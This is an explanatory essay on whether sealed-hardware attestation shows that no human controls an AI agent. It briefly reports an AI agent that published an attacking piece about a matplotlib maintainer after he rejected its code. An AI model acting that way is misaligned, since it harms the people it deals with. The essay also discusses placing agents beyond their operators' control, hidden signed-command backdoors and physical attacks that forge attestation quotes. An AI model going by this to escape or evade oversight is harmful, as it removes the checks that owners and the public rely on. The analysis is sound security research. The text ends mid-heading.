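# What proving no human control does and does not establish about an AI agent

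## The claim that no human controls an agent

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out actions, such as posting messages, sending emails or moving money. Most agents run on computers that a person or company can log in to, and whoever logs in can usually read the agent's passwords, rewrite its instructions or post in its name. Since 2024, some developers have instead put agents inside sealed hardware. The hardware keeps the passwords from everyone, including the developers, and signs a statement that lets outsiders check which program is running. Based on that statement, the developers claim that no human controls the agent. Whether the statement supports the claim depends first on what parts make up the agent and who can access each one.

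### The parts of an agent and the people around it

At the centre is the model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, define an agent very sparely, as a pair: a core (the model) and a set of permitted tools. At each step the core reads a transcript h, which holds everything that has happened so far, and produces

(y, T) = Core(h)

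where y is some text and T is a set of tool calls, each with the name of a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tools, adds their results to the transcript and calls the core again.

Working agents have more parts around that loop. The prompt is the standing text that opens the transcript and sets out the agent's role and rules. Memory is whatever the program stores and looks up later. The control loop is ordinary code that determines when to call the model and what to do with its answer. Tools connect the program to outside systems, and many of them work through accounts, such as a social media profile, a mailbox or a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the password or key to an account can act through it. Nous Research, an AI company that ran an early experiment with a sealed agent, listed much the same parts and noted that in a normal set-up the developer could control all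 of them.

Running an agent can involve several parties. The launching developer builds, configures and starts it. The host owns or runs the machine on which it executes. A model provider is involved if the agent sends its transcripts to a model on someone else's servers. The public writes to the agent, reads what it produces and may try to check it. An operator is anyone with a privileged way to act on the agent while it runs, such as a login to the machine or a copy of the passwords. The operator is often the launching developer. Some deployments involve more parties. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) considers cloud deployments in which the model, the add-on that adapts it to a task, the tools and the other agents may all come from different parties, and any of them can affect what the agent does.

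### Why anyone wants a proof

A post by an agent and a post by a person look the same to a reader. People easily confused the two on Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Accounts there seemed to found a religion and draft manifestos against humanity, and well-known technologists, including Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, shared the posts with some awe. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy highlighted.

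Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how common this was. Agents on the forum normally woke on a timer, every four hours or more, so evenly spaced posts suggest that nobody was prompting the agent by hand. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1.0, which Li reads as human-influenced. The rest fell in between. Promotional language and similar markers in the posts showed no significant relation to timing, so Li relies mainly on evidence from a 44-hour outage, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors active in the first six hours after the restart, against 36.9% overall. That fits Li's reading, but it would also fit owners who only monitored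 their agents more closely. The need to rely on indirect evidence from post timing suggests why a proof would be useful.

There is more reason for doubt when money is involved. Grigor and colleagues point to developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and to others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or approve a salary. In other cases, the agent's operator is unknown. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how an agent attacked a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, after he rejected its code. Nobody knew whose agent it was, and its operator came forward only later.

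A developer can promise to stay out of an agent's account, but, as Nous Research put it, people cannot forget on purpose. Someone who has seen the password may have copied it or may remember it, and the account's followers cannot tell. The operators of Truth Terminal, a popular AI persona on the social network X, pasted the model's text into the site by hand. They may have copied it exactly, but their followers had to trust that they did.

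### The tee_hee_he experiment

In October 2024 Nous Research and Teleport, a group linked to the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, set out to remove the need for that trust. Their agent, tee_hee_he, went live on X on 29 October, according to a timeline by Phala, a company that supplies sealed hardware for agents. It posted every thirty minutes and held its own Ethereum wallet. The makers gave the program the passwords to an existing email account and X account, and it replaced both passwords with ones it generated inside the sealed hardware. It also deleted any linked phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all open sessions, so the makers could no longer log in.

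The program's makers claimed that if any AI cannot show exclusive ownership of its accounts, "then it's not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet." Their experiment was more modest than that claim. After seven days the program would print the credentials to a log so that the makers could recover the account, and they could switch off the machine at any time. The model itself ran on outside hardware through a service called OpenRouter, which they explicitly trusted to handle the queries faithfully. Their announcement also described the goal as an AI with no human pulling the strings "besides setting up the system", which is a broad exception.

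### How an enclave proves what it runs

The sealed area is an enclave, or trusted execution environment. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read and change anything in the programs that run on it, and so can the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic cryptocurrency initiative IC3, explains that an enclave prevents the layers beneath it from reading or changing what is inside. Most mobile phones contain one, for instance to protect the template of the owner's face. The agent tee_hee_he used Intel's TDX, which isolates an entire virtual machine.

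Isolation by itself would not persuade an outsider, who cannot see the machine. The persuading comes from remote attestation, which has three steps.

1. **Hashing.** As the enclave starts, the system computes a hash of what it loads. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If one letter of the file changes, so does the string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two files that share a string. The resulting hash of program and settings is the measurement. TDX builds it in pieces. A first value covers the virtual firmware, the code that runs first. Further registers then take in later components one at a time, by the rule *new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)*, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The final values therefore depend on every component and on their order.

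2. **Signing.** The program asks for an attestation quote and supplies a short piece of data of its own choice. The hardware signs the measurement, that data and details of its own configuration, with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer. The makers of tee_hee_he used the free field for the name of the X account, and their code requested the quote immediately after the password reset, so a quote with that name in it was evidence that the reset had happened. A program can also create a key pair inside the enclave and put the public key in the field. Anyone can then link later messages to that enclave by checking their signatures.

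3. **Comparing.** A verifier checks that the signature leads back to Intel and that the firmware is a version with no known holes. She then builds the program from its published source, works out what the measurement ought to be and compares that with the value in the quote. Finally she checks that the free field has the account or key she cares about. At no point does she have to take the launching developer's word for which program started.

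Nous Research described the first TDX value, MRTD, as a hash of the whole virtual machine image. Intel's documentation describes MRTD as a check on the virtual BIOS (the start-up firmware), with further reference values or a signature check covering the kernel (the core of the operating system). On a system like the one Intel describes, someone who compares only MRTD may have checked almost nothing of the agent.

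### From a valid quote to "no human controls this agent"

A valid quote establishes facts only about bytes and signatures. Reaching a conclusion about human control from those facts requires a chain of inferences, each with its own assumption.

| What the verifier concludes | What she has to assume |
|---|---|
| Genuine hardware signed this quote. | The manufacturer kept its signing keys safe and certified no fakes. |
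| The enclave loaded software with this measurement. | The processor and its firmware measured correctly. |
| That software is what the developer published. | The same source always builds to the same bytes, and the measurement covers prompt, settings and model as well as code. |
| The software gives no operator a way in. | Competent people read all of it and missed no remote login, hidden command or update channel. |
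| Nobody can read its secrets or change it while it runs. | The isolation holds, even against a host with physical access. |
| Only the program can act through its accounts. | It created or replaced every credential, and neither a recovery route nor the platform's staff can override it. |
| What the accounts do comes from the agent's own processing. | Outside services return honest results, and the host does not distort what goes in or comes out. |
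| No human controls the agent. | "Control" means only steering through a privileged channel after the start. |

The first seven rows are engineering assumptions, which people can test and strengthen. There is a large literature on attacks on the hardware alone. But the more assumptions there are, the greater the chance that at least one fails. For illustration, if each of the seven independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. An automatic check of the signature covers little more than the first row, though people may be tempted to rely on it alone.

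The third row is weaker than it looks because an agent that fetches its prompt from a web address after startup has the same measurement whatever the prompt is. A perfect match would therefore reveal nothing about the agent's instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes to close this gap by explicitly checking the model, the approved tools and the system prompt against a trusted configuration. A quote also describes the enclave at only one moment, and Grigor and colleagues list the replay of old proofs as an unsolved problem in their own system.

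If all seven assumptions hold, no operator can steer the running agent through a privileged channel. This property can be called *independence*. Makers of sealed agents are in a position to prove it, and doing so is a real achievement. The eighth row's assumption is of a different kind because it concerns the meaning of "control", so better hardware cannot make it truer. If "control" means steering through a privileged channel after the start, independence and the absence of human control are the same thing. But the word ordinarily covers more than that. A person who rigs a roulette wheel before the casino opens controls where the ball lands, even though she never touches the wheel during play.

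### Two meanings of autonomy

Much of the discussion of sealed agents uses "autonomous" where the table has "no human controls", and that word is ambiguous too. Allen and colleagues, who devote one of their "misconceptions" to it, distinguish *intelligence autonomy* from *execution autonomy*. An agent has intelligence autonomy, the sense used in the AI literature, if it acts on its own perception, learning and experience and does not strictly follow rules that someone wrote in advance. A program has execution autonomy, the sense used by people who work on blockchains, if nobody can easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down.

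A program can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A smart contract, a program that the many computers of a blockchain all execute, may only pay out a fixed sum every month and still be very hard for anyone to stop. Current AI agents already have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but whoever administers their servers can turn them off. Allen and colleagues dispute the belief that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous. They argue that the wallet adds automation rather than either kind of autonomy, since it lets the agent pay without waiting for a person's approval.

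The same test applies to enclaves. An enclave contributes nothing to intelligence autonomy; it would protect a coin-flipping program just as well. It provides one part of execution autonomy, resistance to tampering, but not another, resistance to shutdown. The makers of tee_hee_he acknowledged this when they said they could shut it down.

Critics of Moltbook also used the word "puppet", but their complaint was different from Nous Research's. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that even the posts bots had written were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had set up the bots and written their prompts. An expert in the magazine's article went further, claiming that nothing on the forum happened without explicit human direction. That seems too strong. The human-written configuration files on Moltbook specified an agent's beliefs, personality and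 posting rules, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that some of them probably left the agent considerable latitude. The critics objected to what people decided before the agent ran, whereas Nous Research was worried about who holds the passwords while it runs. An enclave can remove the second kind of control, but the agent tee_hee_he also had human authors, and its attestation quote did not change that.

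### A grants agent

In a hypothetical case, an agent in an enclave holds $100,000 and each week pays $1,000 to one applicant. Anyone can apply through a public web form. Once a week, the control loop sends all the new applications to the model with a prompt asking which project would most benefit the public. The model picks a winner, and the program signs the payment with a key that it generated inside the enclave and that has never left it.

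The model also runs inside the enclave, so no outside provider can alter its answers. This is realistic, since Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 7% for an eight-billion-parameter model on this type of hardware. The developer who launched the agent wrote its prompt and code, picked the model, published everything and started the agent on someone else's machine. Verifiers have checked the quote. If every engineering assumption in the table holds, she has no password, no login and no way to send an update, and the agent is independent in the full sense.

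In the third week the developer's cousin applies, and the developer wants the application to win. She can no longer sign a payment or edit the prompt, but she designed the agent and knows exactly how it reads an application. The question is whether she can use that knowledge to get her cousin paid through the same web form as everyone else.

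## Confidentiality and integrity

Before turning to the web form, the developer of the grants agent could try two more direct attacks. She could read the wallet key out of the machine and pay her cousin herself, or change the program so that it picks her cousin's application. An enclave should prevent the first by keeping the key confidential and the second by protecting the program's integrity. Allen and colleagues list confidentiality and integrity as two of the classic trio of computer security. The third is availability, meaning that the program keeps running, which an enclave does not provide.

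### What each property covers

A little notation makes both properties exact. Let P be the published program, s its stored state (keys, memory, records of past payments) and x whatever input arrives. Running P gives an output y and a new state s′:

(y, s′) = P(s, x)

Integrity holds if every output and every new state really is what P computes from the input and the latest stored state, and nobody outside can make it anything else. The state may change all the time, as long as only P changes it. Confidentiality holds if people outside learn nothing about s beyond what they can work out from the outputs that P releases. (The host can still see when the program is busy and how much data it sends. Practical definitions usually set such leaks aside.)

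"Outside" includes the host, the software beneath the enclave, other customers on the same machine and, once the enclave has started, the developer who launched it. It does not include the chip's manufacturer, whose keys authenticate every quote. Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors, also exclude attackers who physically tamper with the machine, and this exclusion has proved very important.

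Integrity comes in two kinds. What Allen and colleagues call computational integrity means that the stated program ran, so the output is Program(Input). Data integrity means that the input came from the stated source. They call the component that fetches outside data an oracle, and they stress that it can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. If the grants agent looked up each applicant in a public register of charities, data integrity would ensure that the entry came from the register, but the cousin could still have registered a charity that does nothing.

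The distinction also shows how little of tee_hee_he the enclave covered. The program received the outside model's answers as input, so the enclave could at best establish that they came from OpenRouter. It could not establish that OpenRouter had run the stated model on the stated prompt, because that depended on the computational integrity of someone else's computers.

### Why neither property implies the other

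A public blockchain has integrity without confidentiality. Nobody can secretly alter the result of a smart contract, but every computer that executes it can read everything it stores, so a password kept there would not stay secret.

The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message m with a random key k of the same length, has confidentiality without integrity. The encrypted message is

c = m ⊕ k

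where ⊕ flips each bit of m at which k has a 1. Someone who holds c but not k learns nothing about m except its length, however much computing power she has. She can still change it. If she flips some bits of c, the same bits flip in the decrypted message. Suppose the grants agent sent its weekly payment order to a bank in this way. Everyone knows that the order is for $1,000, and in the standard encoding of text the characters 1 and 9 differ by a single bit. The host flips that bit and the bank pays out $9,000. The host has read nothing.

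Real enclaves have a similar gap. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, point out that the memory encryption in current Intel and AMD servers keeps data secret but does not show that the data is current. Without needing to decrypt anything, their attack drops a write to memory, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were new. If the lost write were the grants agent's record of this week's payment, the agent might pay twice.

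### What has to be secret

An agent's credentials need both confidentiality and integrity. Nous Research made roughly this distinction for tee_hee_he. The agent's memory, control loop and model could be public as long as nobody could tamper with them, but its accounts and wallet also had to be secret. Letting someone replace a key is nearly as bad as letting them read it. If the host swapped the agent's new wallet key for one of its own before the agent announced its address, donations would go to a wallet that the host could empty.

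By contrast, publishing the grants agent's prompt would give nobody access to the money. The prompt tells the agent to favour the project that would most benefit the public, and changing a few words of that instruction could redirect every payment. The same is true of the control loop and the model. Memory also needs protection against replacement with an older version, for the reason DDRop illustrates. Some of the memory may have to be secret to protect other people, for instance if it holds applicants' bank details, but the agent's independence does not depend on that secrecy.

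An enclave hides an improper instruction as well as it hides a password. Allen and colleagues note that the hardware can conceal any or all parts of a system, including what the user wanted, the input, the program and the output. An auditor who has the measurement of an unpublished program can confirm that the program has not changed, but cannot tell what it does. Logs raise the same problem. The virtual machine that ran tee_hee_he had no administrator login, and no one could look inside without stopping it. Such a setup prevents developers from meddling with an agent, but also from finding out why it has, for example, rejected every applicant from one city.

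A developer can get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by publishing the code and prompt, keeping only the credentials secret, and having the program release a signed, numbered log of its decisions. The signatures stop the host from altering entries, and gaps in the numbering reveal any entries it withholds. The developer has to build this in before launch, because afterwards nobody can open the enclave to improve the log or reveal a hidden prompt.

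### How the hardware has failed

The argument so far depends on the hardware working as its makers claim. Since autumn 2025, researchers have broken it several times. The cheapest attacks place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced one such attack, Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek gave further details of what it exposed. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers a second, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same group extended it to newer machines. DDRop followed a year later. In the table, SGX is Intel's older type of enclave, SEV and SEV-SNP are AMD's counterparts to TDX, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

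| Attack | Cost of parts | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 | Readable contents of SGX memory; a break of SEV attestation | KU Leuven; SecurityWeek |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | The key that signs SGX quotes, and so forged quotes | SecurityWeek |
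| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and so forged SGX and TDX quotes; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Chuang and colleagues |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, access to protected memory and forged quotes | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss the danger as impractical outside a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted a key from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and with it they could sign any report. Their attack defeated the protection of every application that relied on dstack, the framework tee_hee_he had run on a year before. They also passed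 off the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. It also reports that the TEE.fail team forged a quote with nonsense measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

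For the grants agent, a stolen attestation key is worse than a leak. A host that has the key can run a different program, one with a login for the developer, and still issue quotes that carry the published measurement, so a verifier who follows every step of the checking procedure will find nothing wrong.

These cases also show that the two properties, though logically separate, depend on each other in practice. The Hacker News (2025) quotes researchers who class WireTap as mainly a breach of confidentiality and Battering RAM as mainly one of integrity, but who say the result is the same. An attacker who can only read protected memory can still destroy the evidence of integrity, because that evidence depends on a secret signing key. Breaking integrity can also expose secrets, as in *RMPocalypse*, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Researchers overwrote eight bytes of the table that protects memory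 ownership, which voided integrity altogether and let them read the protected memory and forge attestation.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, Intel lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a correction to the processor's built-in instructions) can change the memory encryption, so a patch for existing Intel chips is unlikely. The weakness arose because the designers gave up some earlier safeguards to protect up to a terabyte of memory, where older chips had protected 512 megabytes.

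Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents machines in a guarded data centre, but much less so for an agent whose selling point is that nobody has to trust the host.

#### Attacks through software

Some attacks need no physical access, so manufacturers cannot exclude them as physical attacks. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host could use software alone to read and write the memory of an AMD SEV-SNP machine and forge its attestation reports. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the attack had a 100% success rate and that AMD has released patches for three generations of processor.

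Other attacks came before and after it. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* summarises StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, which let a host run its own code inside AMD's protected machines, and two attacks from November. *SKYFALL* extracts data from these machines, and *Mior* (2026) can also change their memory and forge valid reports. AMD dates its first fixes for both to August, but planned to give server makers the remaining firmware only in November and December, so many machines were probably still exposed when the attacks became public. Such fixes help a careful verifier, who can refuse quotes from machines with old firmware, but they do not help with interposers.

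#### Knowing where the machine is

Since nobody can patch the physical weakness, the remaining defence is to know who has the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some deployments now check that a processor sits in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks are difficult. At the time of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a TDX quote from Google's cloud had no signature showing that the machine was in Google's buildings, and the paper's author could produce a similar-looking quote from a basement. Intel has published a scheme that lets a host sign for the particular processors it owns, but the tools for it had not yet shipped.

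Even when it works, such a check replaces trust in the developer with trust in a company and its technicians, so the verifier no longer trusts only mathematics and hardware. That may be a good exchange, since a large cloud provider has little reason to care whether the developer's cousin gets $1,000.

Another response is to run copies of the agent on several hosts. The same post explains that this strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality, because one honest host is enough to notice that the copies disagree, while any dishonest host can leak a secret that all of them hold. Suppose each of five hosts has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance that all five are dishonest, so that no honest copy exposes a false result, is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The chance that at least one is dishonest and can steal the shared wallet key is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

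That second number applies to a real design, Secret Network, a blockchain whose participating machines all held the same master key. Chuang and colleagues attacked it and obtained the key for the whole network through a single machine. Splitting a key among hosts, so that none of them ever has all of it, avoids this problem but is considerably slower. Comparing copies also requires them to give identical answers to identical applications, which takes some care to arrange with a language model.

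### Whether anyone can forge the signatures

All the forgeries above required access to a machine, but a flaw in the mathematics of digital signatures could remove that requirement. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

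It is not known whether the weaknesses affect attestation quotes. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has identified the affected standards or said how badly the flaws damage them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording of a US National Security Agency notice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that the larger P-384 curve might be adequate for now. If he is right, Intel's SGX and TDX quotes, which are signed with a method based on the 256-bit curve P-256, are in more danger than AMD's, which use P-384.

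Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's older guidance already specified P-384, so its appearance in the new notice is weak evidence. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers everything based on elliptic curves or on RSA, another widespread method (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His advice is sensible for planning, but it does not establish which methods are weak.

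The agent's own keys may also be at risk. Ethereum wallets like the one tee_hee_he held depend on a different 256-bit curve, which Valsorda does not name. If that curve were broken, someone could calculate the wallet's private key from public information, however well the enclave guarded it.

### A sealed program that obeys its developer

Now suppose that none of these attacks works. The hardware is perfect, every signature is sound and the machine belongs to an honest stranger. The developer can still control the grants agent if she prepares for it before launch. She adds one rule to the control loop:

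*If an application carries a valid signature made with the developer's key, carry out the command in it. Otherwise, treat it as an ordinary application.*

The program contains only the public half of the key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. She keeps the private half on her laptop. She publishes the code with this rule in it, and verifiers find that its measurement matches the quote. In the third week she submits a signed command through the public web form, telling the program to pay her cousin. The program checks the signature and pays. She could as easily have told it to hand over the whole balance or adopt a new prompt.

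The developer has full control even though the quote is valid and both confidentiality and integrity have held. Nobody has read the wallet key, including the developer, who doesn't need to because the program signs on her behalf. Nobody has changed the program, and the payment is exactly what the published code computes from that input. Data integrity has held too, since the command came from the holder of the key.

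The notation shows why better hardware would not help. If P₀ is the original grants program, the new one is

P(s, x) = Obey(s, x) if x bears her signature, and P₀(s, x) otherwise

The definitions of confidentiality and integrity do not restrict what program P may be. Both properties can hold for any program sealed in an enclave, so they do not show whether the program takes orders. Someone has to read the code to determine that.

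Testing the program is a poor substitute for reading it. A tester without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, so the program will treat every application she sends as an ordinary one. The enclave may even help hide what the developer has done. If the web form encrypts applications and the program publishes only the winner's name, the public will see one applicant receive $1,000, as in any other week.

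A reader of the code would quickly spot the rule if it were written as plainly as it is above. But real programs are longer, and features with legitimate purposes can give the developer the same power. She could do everything the rule allows through a channel that installs any update she signs, an emergency override, or a settings file that the program fetches from her website. A reader therefore has to check, for every input, whether an operator could use it to steer the agent. The formal test of non-interference makes this question precise.

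For example, the code of tee_hee_he was written to release the account's credentials after seven days. The makers announced this in advance, and it was a sensible precaution for an experiment. But on the eighth day people would have the passwords, while the measurement would still match the published code and every hardware guarantee would still hold. By the exact definition, even confidentiality would be intact, because the program itself had released the passwords.

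## Non-interference after launch

Confidentiality and integrity both concern access, but the developer of the obedient grants program has influence and does not need access. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines non-interference, a property that concerns influence directly. Alice does not interfere with Bob if nothing she does to a system changes what he sees of it.

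Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates their definition and gives a reason to prefer it to rules about who may read or alter which data. It is easy to build a system, such as the obedient program, that follows those rules exactly and is still obviously insecure.

### Deleting the operator's inputs

The definition compares two histories. Let α be the list of inputs that the agent has received since launch, in order, each labelled with the channel it came through. The operation *purge* deletes every input from the party that should have no influence and leaves the rest in place. Let O(α) be everything that other people observe after α. The operator does not interfere if

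O(α) = O(purge(α)) for every possible history α

So other people must see exactly what they would have seen if the operator had never sent anything.

This version suits a program that always gives the same output for the same inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same history can differ even if no operator exists. For such an agent the probabilities have to match instead:

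Pr[O(α) = o] = Pr[O(purge(α)) = o] for every history α and every possible record of outputs o

Here o has to be the whole record of payments, not just the latest one. Suppose two people apply every week and each has a 50% chance of being paid. If an operator's command made the program repeat last week's winner, the odds for any single week would still be 50%, but one applicant would now get all the money.

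Nobody can check this equation by watching the agent, because the public sees only one history and one draw from the distribution, never the purged history for comparison. Even a tester with her own copy of the agent would struggle to detect small effects. To tell a 50% chance from a 51% chance, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, she would need about 39,000 runs with the operator's inputs and as many without, whereas the grants agent makes only 52 payments a year.

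### A three-step history

Suppose the grants agent has a maintenance port, a connection that only the developer can write to. One week the agent receives three inputs:

1. a village library applies for money to buy books;
2. the developer sends a message through the port, "Prefer projects run by young people";
3. her 22-year-old cousin applies for money to build a skate park.

The model then chooses a winner, and the public sees who gets paid. Purging the developer's message leaves only the two applications in the history.

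Consider two versions of the program. The logging version writes messages from the port to a log that the model never sees. The steering version adds them to the prompt. With some invented probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

| Version | Cousin's chance with the message | Cousin's chance after purging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 30% | 30% | Passes |
| Steering | 80% | 30% | Fails |

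The test is whether the developer's message changed the odds, because the cousin might still win under the logging version and lose under the steering version.

The logging version has passed only for this history, but the definition covers all histories, including those with commands that no tester could produce. The obedient program fails on such a history. The developer's signed command arrives through the public web form, but the program gives it a privilege that no other application has, so it counts as an operator's input. The cousin is certain to win if the history includes the command, but has only his ordinary chance if it doesn't.

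The inputs need careful labeling. If the developer typed her sentence about young people into the web form as an ordinary applicant, purge would not remove it, because the form is open to everyone.

### From one history to all of them

There are infinitely many histories, so a proof needs a shortcut. Rushby presents one that Goguen and Meseguer published in a later paper, the *unwinding theorem*. The prover first decides when two states of the program look alike to the public. For the grants agent, they might look alike if they have the same prompt, applications, balance and record of payments. She then checks three conditions:

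- **Output consistency:** states that look alike produce the same outputs.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look alike and receive the same input, the resulting states look alike too.
- **Local respect:** an operator's input leaves the state looking as it did before.

If all three hold, no history can violate non-interference, because each operator's input leaves the public's view unchanged and no later step can reveal a hidden difference. For a randomized program, the prover compares the probabilities of outputs and next states. The steering version fails local respect because the message changes the prompt.

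In an agent built around a neural network, the model's answer depends only on its transcript, its weights and its source of randomness. If the operator's messages never affect any of these, they cannot affect the answer. The prover therefore doesn't need to work out how the model would respond to a given sentence, which nobody can do by reading billions of weights. The prover can concentrate on the control loop, which is ordinary code.

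Her description of the state must include everything that matters. If the logging version also gave the model a tool for searching the program's logs, the developer's message could still reach the transcript. Rushby describes a famous case of such an omission in the Bell and La Padula model, an influential set of rules for military computers. It left out the tables that recorded who could access what, so it placed no limits on information that passed through them. For an agent, settings files, update mechanisms and the random number generator are easy to forget.

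A proof about a design may also fail to carry over to the finished program. *Safety* properties, which state that a system will never do a particular bad thing, survive when programmers fill in the details of a design. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, a tutorial on this theory, warns that security properties tend not to survive this step. Suppose the grants agent's design allows it to break ties either way, and a programmer makes the program break them according to the last message from the maintenance port. The design still allows every payment, but the developer now decides all the ties.

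### What a host can do without breaking in

Almost no real agent satisfies the strict definition with respect to its host. Whoever can stop the machine can change what the public sees, for example by preventing a payment. The host also carries all the agent's traffic, so it can interfere in subtler ways. It could delay the library's application until after the weekly deadline, withhold the signed payment to the library, or reorder the applications, since a model's choice may depend on which one comes first in its transcript. The host can do all of this without reading the wallet key or changing the program.

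Good design can reduce these powers. If applicants encrypt their applications with a public key whose matching private key exists only in the enclave, the host cannot read an application to tell whether it is the library's or the cousin's, although its size, timing or sender's address may reveal this. This confidentiality helps protect the agent from steering. If the program also publishes a signed list of the applications it has received, the library can discover that its own never arrived. The host can still disrupt the agent, but it is harder to do so in the cousin's favour unnoticed.

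### Writing exceptions into the policy

Since some interference is unavoidable and some is desirable, security theorists needed a way to permit it selectively. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a public network. Plain messages arrive on the Red side, and messages leave for the network from the Black side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the header goes around it through a bypass because the network has to read the address. Red must be able to interfere with Black for any message to get through, but if it could do so freely, it could send secrets out unencrypted. The right policy, of a kind theorists call *intransitive*, lets Red influence the encryption unit and the bypass, and lets those influence Black, but does not let Red influence Black directly.

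The original purge cannot express this, because it deletes everything Red did and then requires Black to see no difference. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first really satisfactory fix, a rule that deletes an input only if no permitted intermediary acts after it.

Suppose the developer of the grants agent can propose a new prompt, but the program adopts it only if a panel of past grant winners approves. The developer may influence the panel, and the panel may influence the agent. Two histories show how the repaired rule works:

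- **Application, proposal, application.** The panel never acted, so the rule deletes the proposal. The chances of each applicant must be the same with and without it.
- **Application, proposal, approval, application.** The panel acted after the proposal, so the rule keeps it. The new prompt may change who wins.

The exception is wider than it looks because Haigh and Young's rule depends on whether the panel acted afterwards, not on what it decided. If the developer proposes a prompt and the panel then approves a new colour for the web page, the rule no longer deletes the proposal. A program that secretly adopted the rejected prompt when the panel approved the colour would pass. The policy also does not restrict how an intermediary behaves, so a panel of the developer's friends would satisfy it. Rushby calls the intermediary's behaviour a separate problem.

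*Declassification*, the deliberate release of protected information, works similarly. In Rushby's example, information may move from Top Secret to Confidential only through a trusted "Downgrader". The planned release of tee_hee_he's passwords after seven days was a declassification that also became an exception to the policy of no human control, since anyone who received the passwords could post.

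That release also means the policy changed over time, as does any policy for a sealed agent, because the developer may do whatever she likes before launch and much less afterwards. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) shows that changing policies have at least two reasonable interpretations, one based on the influence they permit and the other on the influence they prohibit by omission. In general the two differ, so if a policy is vague about when an exception begins and ends, it can be unclear whether an agent complies.

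The whole result depends on the list of exceptions. Even the obedient program would pass under a policy that exempted "commands signed by the developer". A claim of non-interference that leaves out its exceptions therefore tells a reader very little. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, divides the work of defining security into four stages: find out what a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system and verify that the system meets the requirement. "No human controls this agent" expresses a need, but nobody could verify it as it stands. For tee_hee_he, a more exact requirement might read:

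*From the password reset until the seventh day, no input from the makers or the host changes the probability of any post, except that the makers can stop the machine and the host can delay or withhold its traffic. OpenRouter can return any answer, and the staff of X can act on the account.*

This is less exciting than the announcement, but a follower of the account could read it and decide whether she minds.

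### Authentic outputs from a dishonest host

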